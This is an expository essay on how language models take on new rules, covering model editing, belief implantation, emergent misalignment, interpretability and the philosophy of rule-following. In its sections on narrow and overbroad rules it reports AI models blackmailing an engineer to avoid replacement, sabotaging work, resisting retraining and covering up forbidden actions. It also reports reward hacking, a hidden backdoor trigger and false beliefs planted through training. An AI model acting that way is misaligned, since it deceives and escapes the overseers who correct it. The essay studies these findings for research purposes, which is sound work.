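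*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that change the context with methods that change the weights. Methods that revised the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use was best at taking in changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. That sensitivity matters outside the laboratory, where users would often supply the verdicts. If the chatbot adjusted its weights after every objection, the employee's correction about dates could last beyond Monday, but so could a false correction from somebody else, and both would affect everyone who used the model.

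## Giving a trained model new rules, 2022–2026

The employee who objected on Monday corrected one date, but the company wants a rule for all its future letters. Someone at the company can change the context by adding "Put the day first in dates" to the instructions that precede each conversation. The developer can change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, such as letters with the day first. In model editing, an engineer instead calculates the change to the weights directly, for one fact or behaviour at a time. Developers can also write documents that state the rule and explain the reasons for it, then train the model on them as if they were part of its original training text.

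Any of these may get the chatbot to write 4/3 on the next letter, but they differ in what else they change. The rule might or might not apply to spreadsheets, to a letter to a customer in Chicago, or to a date quoted from an American contract. A new employee who knew why the company had the rule could work out most of these cases.

### Instructions in the context

A language model follows instructions because of earlier training. A model trained only to predict text might respond to "Put the day first in dates" by writing another office rule. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with answers that follow them, and reward it for obeying. After this training, an instruction in the context makes answers that follow it more likely, even if that instruction never appeared in training.

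Researchers test whether trained models can follow new rules by giving them instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 25 kinds of instruction, and by 2025 leading models followed most of them. In July 2025 Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench, which has 58 new kinds. Several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50% on it, so part of their earlier success came from training on familiar kinds of instruction. Models followed unfamiliar instructions better after reinforcement learning on a wider range of checkable ones.

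Models also make mistakes when given long lists of rules. In another test from July 2025, Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, with a separate instruction for each word. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the full list and included about 69% of the words. Even a model that obeys each instruction 99% of the time would, if its failures were independent, obey all of 100 instructions only 37% of the time and all of 500 less than 1% of the time.

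Instructions can also conflict, and developers usually want the company's standing instructions to override a user's requests. In 2025, Yilin Geng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on simple conflicts, such as one instruction to answer in capitals and another to use lower case. The models usually obeyed either instruction when it was given alone. When given both, every model obeyed the higher-ranking one less than half the time.

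Newer models could play Earthborne Rangers from its rulebook, so unfamiliar rules are no longer much of an obstacle in themselves. But following instructions more reliably doesn't settle what an instruction covers. "Put the day first in dates" doesn't mention quotations, so a model that obeys it perfectly still has to either reorder the dates it quotes from the American contract or leave them as they are.

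### Editing a fact in the weights

Changing the weights directly requires some idea of what they do. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the parts of a model that matter most when it recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so that the model often failed, and restored the network's original internal values one place at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the values at a single place in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

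Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers work somewhat like a lookup table. A layer's weights, *W*, turn a key *k*, the numbers that represent the subject, into a value *Wk*, the numbers that represent what the model has stored about it. Their editing method, ROME, finds a value *v* that would make the model answer "Rome" when somebody asks where the Eiffel Tower is. It then replaces the weights with

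*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a list of numbers scaled so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. The new weights therefore turn *k* into *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. For any other key *j*, the value changes by (*v* − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*j*, and it stays the same if *u*ᵀ*j* is zero. ROME chooses *u* with the help of a sample of Wikipedia text, so as to disturb the keys that commonly occur there as little as possible.

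Suppose a layer has only two weights and outputs 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8).

| | Weights | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Edit with *u* = (1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Edit with *u* = (1, −0.75) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

Both edits move the tower to Rome. The simpler one also moves the Louvre most of the way there, because the two keys are similar, while the other leaves the Louvre in Paris. But with only two weights, even the better edit can't leave every other landmark unchanged. The value for a third landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) would fall from 1.1 to 0.4. Real layers have far more weights, but they also store far more facts.

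The web page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes using this method to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The edited model then used the new location in very different contexts. *But is it really in Rome*, an independent investigation of the method, quotes an edited model's claim that the tower is right across from St Peter's Basilica, but warns that the edit is more finicky than readers might assume. For instance, an edit works in only one direction, so a model that has learned to put the Space Needle in another city may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Other researchers later found that knowing where a fact seems to be stored hardly helps predict which edits will succeed, so ROME's success is weaker evidence for the lookup table than it first appeared.

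### If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome

Editing a model to change only the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" leaves it inconsistent, but changing everything associated with the tower erases true information.

| Question | Answer after the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| Which currency do visitors need? | The euro | France and Italy both use it |
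| Can one walk there from the Louvre in ten minutes? | No | The Louvre is still in Paris |
| Whom is it named after? | Gustave Eiffel | The name doesn't depend on the city |
| Where is the Champ de Mars, the park beside it? | Paris | Only the tower has moved |
| What was the main attraction of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris? | Unclear | The tower may have moved later, or the Romans may have built it |

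The rating instructions in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) use the same edit and treat the location of the Champ de Mars as a fact the edit should not change. One sample passage gets the top rating for keeping the park in Paris, but it does so by leaving the Eiffel Tower there too, as if the edit had not been made.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, measured such consequences with thousands of edits and six kinds of follow-up question. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should have Prince as a sibling, and the new fact should also hold when Prince is called by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. The answer to a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the brother's. Prince's sister Tyka should remain his sister, and his mother should stay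 the same.

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only follow-up questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. Even so, methods that changed the weights averaged 38% to 66% on these questions. They nearly always passed the test with the alternative name but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. When a person or place is famous, the model has stored more facts that depend on the edited one, so an edit has more to update.

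Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the weight edits, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on the LLaMA model. An instruction doesn't change the weights, and it lets the model work out the consequences with its existing abilities.

Later editing methods have not removed the difficulty. Huang, Liu and colleagues applied five of them to GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but the edits also disturbed 65% of those that should have stayed the same. These unwanted changes were more common when a fact's key was closer to the key of the edited fact. This fits the two-weight example, in which an edit spreads to subjects with similar keys. Logical consequences don't follow that pattern. If an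 edit moves the Eiffel Tower, the answer to a question about train tickets to the tower should change, but the location of the Louvre should not, even though the Louvre resembles the tower.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that plans the changes to related facts together and rejects an edit if the plan looks unsafe. It improved both kinds of score by at least 7%. GPT-J dates from 2021, so these figures don't show how well a leading 2026 model would perform.

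### Belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that better engineering alone can't solve model editing, because nobody has fully specified what a solution would be. Editors want a model's beliefs to remain consistent after it receives new information. Philosophers have studied this problem, which they call belief revision, for decades. In the best-known theory, from 1985, an agent who learns something that contradicts its beliefs gives up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. But philosophers have never agreed on how to decide which beliefs those are. If they can't say what a rational agent should believe after learning something new, nobody can fully specify the correct answers for an edited model.

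One of their examples is learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which that is. The World's Fair entry in the Eiffel Tower table raises the same difficulty. Extreme edits are harder still. If the Moon were made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese or somebody would have lied about the rocks, and almost everything people believe about the solar system would need revision.

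Two rational agents with different background beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a tester would have to know an edited model's other beliefs to judge it fairly. The source of a claim matters too. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London would ask who said so, but an edit provides only the sentence. And a model trained on text by millions of authors may not have one set of beliefs. If it imitates different speakers in different contexts, an edit might change its answers only when it imitates some of them.

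This argument is strongest for the edits researchers like to test, mostly invented falsehoods. People revise their beliefs every day without a theory of belief revision, and they agree on most of the consequences when a footballer changes clubs or a company changes its date convention. So the unsolved problem limits how precisely anybody can grade an edited model, but it doesn't show that models can't revise their beliefs as well as people do. Hase and his co-authors also cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood into a model is easier than correcting its mistake. Tests that turn truths into falsehoods may therefore make editing look better at correcting errors than it is.

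Hase and colleagues wanted a case with definite correct answers, so they built an artificial world of 100,000 facts about named people and things. Some facts made others more likely; for example, someone educated at a school of architecture was probably an architect. The researchers trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about this world, and gave the same sentences to a program that calculated the exact probability of each claim by Bayesian updating.

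After every edit, the model gave the new answer to the targeted question. But when the Bayesian program changed its answer to a related question, the edited model agreed with it only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit changed which university a woman had attended, the model didn't change its answer about her most likely occupation. It also didn't become more inclined to accept the new sentence when the words "is true" followed it. The researchers point out that their model was tiny and lacked basic logical skills that larger models have. The experiment shows that an edit can change a model's answer without revising its belief, but not how often this happens in a large model.

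### Training on documents

A model originally learns its facts from many texts that mention them in different ways, and developers can teach it new claims the same way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of making Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, such as that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F (it is 350°F). They wrote the claim into the prompt as persuasively as possible, edited the model's weights directly, or trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

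They then tested whether the claim affected answers to questions that didn't mention it. For instance, they asked for a smart oven's program, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompt and the documents affected such answers, but the weight edits mostly didn't. The prompted model often stopped affirming the claim in response to another model's arguments against it. The model trained on documents usually kept affirming it, even after being told that it had just been trained on something false.

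Training on documents worked less well when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that contained the cube rule, it identified the rule as wrong. Which rule the model used thus depended on how they asked. What a model learns from documents persists, which is useful if the documents are right but makes a false rule harder to remove.

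### Rules that stay too narrow

Companies use the same methods to teach models how to behave. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested models from several developers in fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent at a company and could do something unethical to achieve its goal. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude models of that period often blackmailed him.

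In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's bad behaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant resists the temptation, but the average rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They next generated and trained on answers in which the assistant also discussed its values and why it would not do such a thing. The rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant had behaved well in both sets of examples.

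Even the better result might reflect a narrow rule. Examples of good behaviour in stories of this kind fit both "act ethically" and the grue-like rule "act ethically in stories of this kind". Training on such stories did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits with different situations. So the researchers wrote another set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, without being tempted or acting itself. Training on these improved results on the original tests as much as the best set of temptation stories did, using about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved the model's behaviour in the audits.

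Anthropic has also published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. Turing used the United States Constitution as a comparison for the fixed rules that govern how a machine's other rules change, but Claude has to learn its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss this constitution and on stories about AI systems that follow it. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that could recite more of the constitution also tended to act on it more, so they had learned more than its wording.

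The models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a story had another name. Apparently it had learned some of its good behaviour as a rule about a character called Claude, much as a new employee might think the company's date convention applies to only one department.

Anthropic used these methods in its released models starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training of this kind often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In some tests, models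 have also acted to keep their earlier values during retraining.

Some fixes do carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But good tests already existed for these faults. Testing is harder when a developer doesn't know in which situations a rule will fail.

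### Rules that spread too far

Fine-tuning can also change much more than the developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were hostile or harmful, including some that recommended enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

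In a second version of the training data, the assistant supplied the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. With this version, the hostile answers to the selected questions disappeared, so the code alone had not caused them. Supplying flawed code for a class fits the rule "do what the user asks". Slipping it to someone who trusts the assistant also fits "harm the user", a rule that applies far beyond programming. As with Claude's temptation stories, changing the apparent reason for an act changed how broadly the model generalized from it.

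Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave hostile answers when the marker was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have missed the problem.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI largely reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples, so a bad rule that has spread widely is not necessarily hard to remove.

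In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the effect can arise without anyone writing harmful examples. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, cheating was no longer evidence of a willingness to break rules. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

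Models can also extend harmless lessons beyond the cases they were trained on. In December 2025 Betley and a partly different team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give the names that a book from the 1830s used for 208 bird species. The model then often wrote as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and described the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The rules "use old names for birds" and "write as people did in the nineteenth century" fit the examples equally well. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, without naming him. The model took on his character and gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects.

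By the end of 2026, machines can clearly take on rules their makers did not build in. A user can state a rule in a sentence, and a developer can make one last by training. But nobody can yet reliably control how far a rule extends. An engineer could read the conditions of each rule in an expert system, even if the rule's effects on thousands of others were hard to foresee. After fine-tuning, there may be no written conditions to read. A company that wants its chatbot to write dates with the day first in letters, but not in quotations from American contracts, can improve its chances by saying so, explaining that the rule exists to spare its own readers confusion, and including a few contracts in the training examples. It would still have to check how the chatbot handles documents the examples don't cover, such as invoices.

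## Which rule a network has learned: the debate over language models, 2023–2026

Testing a chatbot on a few invoices shows how it dates those invoices, but many rules would produce the same dates. Researchers have therefore also tried to find the rule in the network's weights. They have studied addition more closely than almost any other skill. Kripke's sceptic also used addition, so their findings can help us ask how far knowing a network's mechanism would settle which rule it has learned.

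### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 68 + 57 came to 12, not 125. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

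The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number into an angle. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle 360° × *ka*/113.
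2. It combines the two angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. This gives the position of the sum on the circle.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position of the sum. The cosine is 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores highest.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

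A single circle would barely separate neighbouring answers. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

The researchers checked this account by removing frequencies from the calculation. Removing any one of the five made the answers much worse, while removing all the others made them slightly better.

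They also followed the five circles through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. It built the circle method between then and pass 9,400, while its results on new pairs hardly changed. It lost the memorised answers and began to do well on new pairs only after that. So for thousands of passes, the weights contained evidence of a general method that no test of the network's answers would have revealed.

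Memorising and the circle method both fit every training pair, so the training data underdetermine which one the network learns. A penalty on large weights led the network to the circle method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without that penalty or something like it, the network never generalised. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the training settings can lead networks to add in qualitatively different ways, even when they give the same answers.

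### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, where numbers appear in prices, dates and football scores. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) nevertheless found similar circles in three models with six to eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%.

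These models represent a number by its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and also along a line. The number 27, for instance, is at step 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 27 on the last. To find out whether GPT-J uses these positions, the researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its internal state for the first number with the state their formula predicted for another number. This shifted the model's answer towards the sum for the other number, about 86% as strongly as copying in the model's own state for that number did.

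Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two numbers, though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric formulas. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add numbers by combining rough and exact methods. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, the other finds that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. The rule a model states can therefore differ from the process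 behind its answer.

Some of this machinery also works outside arithmetic problems. Researchers at Anthropic found that the component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The model has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

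Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a single addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that handles sums, days of the week and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The researchers could change the month the model gave by changing the module's output, but they had to amplify the module's signals to many times their natural strength. A memorised list of sums would not easily explain why the model uses one mechanism for all three tasks.

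### Does a mechanism refute quus?

Suppose researchers had a complete account of how a network adds. If the network computed quus, some part of it would have to respond differently to numbers of 57 or more. If the researchers found no such part, they could rule out quus as a prediction of what the network will answer, which they could never do from a list of past answers.

Existing accounts are far from complete. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for a short prompt. Real networks also have boundaries, such as the sharp break at 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in how GPT-J represents numbers. A tester who used only smaller numbers could easily miss a change in its behaviour at that point.

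Nanda and colleagues' network is easier to deal with because they could test it on every pair of numbers it can receive. We therefore know that it answers 12 to 68 + 57. That answer is right on a clock with 113 hours but wrong in ordinary addition, and the five circles are the same whichever kind of addition we take the network to be doing. As with the calculator that runs out of digits, a description of the mechanism leaves open what the mechanism is for.

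One could appeal to the researchers' intentions, since they chose the clock, but Millikan and Dretske would look at the network's history. Training kept the five circles because they gave the right sums on the clock and needed smaller weights than memorised answers. If the rule had an exception that no training pair tested, that exception would not help explain why the circles survived. This history is a good reason to say that the circles are for modular addition, and researchers could give it only because they knew the mechanism. The same kind of inquiry might show that training had selected a snow detector in the network that confused dogs with wolves.

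The function of GPT-J's circles is harder to identify, because training kept them for helping to predict text. One can argue that they helped by tracking sums, so the fifth of sums that GPT-J gets wrong are failures by a standard set in its training. Someone who rejects the theory that function depends on history will reply that the training explains how the circles arose but doesn't make any answer correct. Examining the network's internals in more detail won't settle that disagreement.

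### A Kripkean test of ten models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument to criticise the usual tests of language models. A language model learns from a finite number of uses of an expression such as "plus", and rules like quus fit those uses too. A test on unfamiliar cases adds only a finite number of further uses, so a high score doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule.

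They propose testing two abilities that could let a learner generalize beyond its examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, in which a procedure works repeatedly on its own output.

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and SmolLM families, with between 135 million and 70 billion weights. None was among the leading models of 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' mode for thinking at length before answering. Their results therefore can't be extended to stronger models, or even to the same Qwen3 models with that mode on.

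For abstraction, they used 214 pairs of word problems. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. When they solved the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% right. When the models had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72%, a difference that a test of final answers alone would mostly have missed.

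The models had more trouble with much larger numbers. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. Llama still found the right formula for more than 85% of the problems. These failures are weak evidence that the models lacked the rule, because a person without pen and paper might also know the formula and get the multiplication wrong.

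The test of recursion is more revealing because the models had to write down each step. Barman and colleagues gave them a procedure for adding two long numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 as the new digit at every step, which would have given 100,000, but its final answer was 96,460, which is correct. It must have reached that answer without following the procedure it was given, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method and describes another.

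In a separate experiment, the researchers trained six small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training examples.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
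| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Kripke's argument does not predict how well anybody adds, although Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. The argument applies equally to a person who has never got a sum wrong, and would apply to a model that could add thousand-digit numbers perfectly. Anyone who calls the collapse a failure has already decided that the models are supposed to be adding.

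The experiment does show that training on shorter sums did not give these six models a method that works for longer ones. Changing how the model represents positions helped a good deal. With labels showing which digits belong in the same column, Qwen3-0.6B got 72.9% of the slightly longer sums right and 34.2% of those three or four digits longer. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, but they gave the model a better inductive bias, so it learned a more general method from the same kind of examples.

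### Arvan's argument about alignment

If no test can prove that a model has learned to add, it is natural to ask whether any test can show that it has learned to be honest. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in a 2024 paper that none can, and he summarised the argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. His target is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. The argument runs as follows:

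1. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny part of the situations it might meet. No language model has ever had power over humanity, for example.
2. The rule "tell humans the truth" fits the observations. So does "tell humans the truth until I gain power over them, then lie".
3. Varying the date or the condition produces infinitely many misaligned rules that fit just as well.
4. So however well a model has behaved, misalignment is always much more probable than alignment.

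Looking inside the network doesn't help, in Arvan's view, because researchers can inspect its workings in only a limited number of cases too.

The first three steps apply Goodman's puzzle about emeralds to honesty, and they are hard to fault. The fourth step fails because it infers a probability from the number of rules. Infinitely many aligned rules, such as "tell the truth until 2030, then tell it in shorter sentences", also fit the evidence. The rules cannot all be equally probable either, because if each had the same probability above zero, enough of them would add up to more than 1.

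Infinitely many rival rules can have a small combined probability. In one example, "always tell the truth" starts with a probability of 1/2, "start lying on day 1" with 1/4, "start lying on day 2" with 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. After ten honest days, infinitely many of the lying rules still fit, but their combined probability at the start was only 1/2,048. The probability of "always tell the truth" has therefore risen to 99.9%.

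That result depends partly on the generous starting probability given to honesty. If honesty starts at one in a thousand and the lying rules share the rest in the same proportions, its probability rises to about 51% after ten honest days and 99.9% after twenty. But if the only rival rule is "tell the truth until you have power, then lie", honest behaviour without power fits both rules equally well, so no amount of it would change their relative probabilities.

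Arvan is therefore right that ordinary testing can't settle the case that worries him most. The answer depends on how probable that rule was to begin with, which evidence about training might show but counting the alternatives can't. The networks' bias toward simple functions is evidence against a rule with an arbitrary date in it, but much weaker evidence against "behave well while people are watching", which is simple and which training could easily reward. Fine-tuning has also produced rules much broader than developers intended. These are better reasons for concern than the existence of infinitely many alternatives.

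In Arvan's example, the model gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026. That date passed without this happening, but anyone can substitute a later one, and infinitely many rules still fit the evidence. Because the number of such rules stays the same whatever happens, it can't measure how strongly the evidence supports anything.

The argument would also rule out knowledge of people. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years might be following the rule "be honest until I run the company". Arvan does not reject the comparison, and writes that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from language models only in the way societies get it from people, through police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

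Arvan's remedy replaces knowledge with control, but control depends on prediction too. Anyone who relies on deterrence expects that threats which worked before will work again, yet the rule "give in to threats until 2030" fits past behaviour as well as "give in to threats" does. If past behaviour is no guide, there is no reason to expect the remedy to work.

A more modest version of his argument, which doesn't depend on claims about infinity, survives this objection. People know a lot, much of it discouraging, about what other people do with power, and they have a similar biology and upbringing to those they judge. They have no such record for language models, which is a reason to be more careful with models than with people.

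### Shared practice

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, also start from the gap between a rule and its applications, but they think people can narrow it. They point out that people have an alignment problem with one another, since no instruction fully determines how to carry it out. Shared training and ways of life mostly lead people to carry out instructions in the same way. Members of the same profession usually agree more closely than people who share only a broad culture, and individual psychology accounts for further differences.

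Someone who knows the speaker well, for example, may take Wittgenstein's order "leave the room and don't leave the room" to mean that they should stay where they are and let their mind wander. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya argue that a machine would need further definitions or instructions to reach that reading. They describe a program that was trained to play the video game Q*bert for points. It learned to jump off the platform repeatedly, luring an enemy to its death each time and earning enough points to replace the life it had lost. The program maximised the score its designers had chosen without learning the score's purpose.

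One remedy is for people to give clearer instructions. Programmers can prove that some programs meet their specifications, but current autonomous systems are too complex for such proofs, and programmers differ in how they use formal languages. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore also want developers to consider the psychological, social and cultural influences on human rule-following when choosing training data. Anthropic's results fit this approach, since explanations and stories improved Claude's behaviour more broadly than examples of the right behaviour alone.

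Their contrast between flexible people and literal machines fits the Q*bert program better than a chatbot, which has learned from text by people of many cultures and can often find a sensible reading of a contradictory order. But they have a good reply to Arvan. People cooperate without first ruling out every strange rule a colleague might be following, and they correct each other when something goes wrong. Machines could be reliable enough for us to work with them in the same way.

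Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya consider only whether a machine's performance matches what people expect, and leave aside whether it thinks or has values. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that even a perfect match would not make a language model a participant in human practices. He holds that in conversations with a model, only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output counts as a reason or as evidence only if people accept it as such.

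Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who described conversation as a practice in which speakers take on commitments and keep track of each other's. An employee who says a letter went out on 4 March can be asked for evidence, can challenge the person who asks, and may lose the company's trust if the claim is false. When the chatbot makes the same claim, the company has to deal with the consequences. Fenoglio calls his criterion "not behavioral but positional" and maintains that no improvement in a model's abilities could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

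This would explain why better models don't persuade people who hold the conceptual reading of the claim. It also means that Fenoglio's conclusion is about the status people give to machines, so it doesn't imply any limit on what machines can learn to do. It is doubtful that a mistake requires accountability. A four-year-old who says 2 + 2 is 5 has made a mistake, though nobody would hold the child to a commitment. Fenoglio could reply that adults already treat the child as a future participant. But then the difference between the child's error and the machine's lies in what adults expect, and they could come to expect something similar of machines.

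Kripke's communal solution required less, since a speaker needed only to agree with other people often enough. Barman and colleagues add that people continue to correct one another, whereas a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past judgements. They are right about tests, but users correct a chatbot in daily use all the time. Although these corrections rarely alter its weights straight away, its developers can train later versions on them.

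### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can enforce the standard instead of a person. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg expected language models to change mathematical practice radically, and argued that the models would not be a neutral tool. They thought that whether to welcome the change would depend on many things. They largely set aside the use of models as assistants, including to convert proofs into a form that a proof checker can read.

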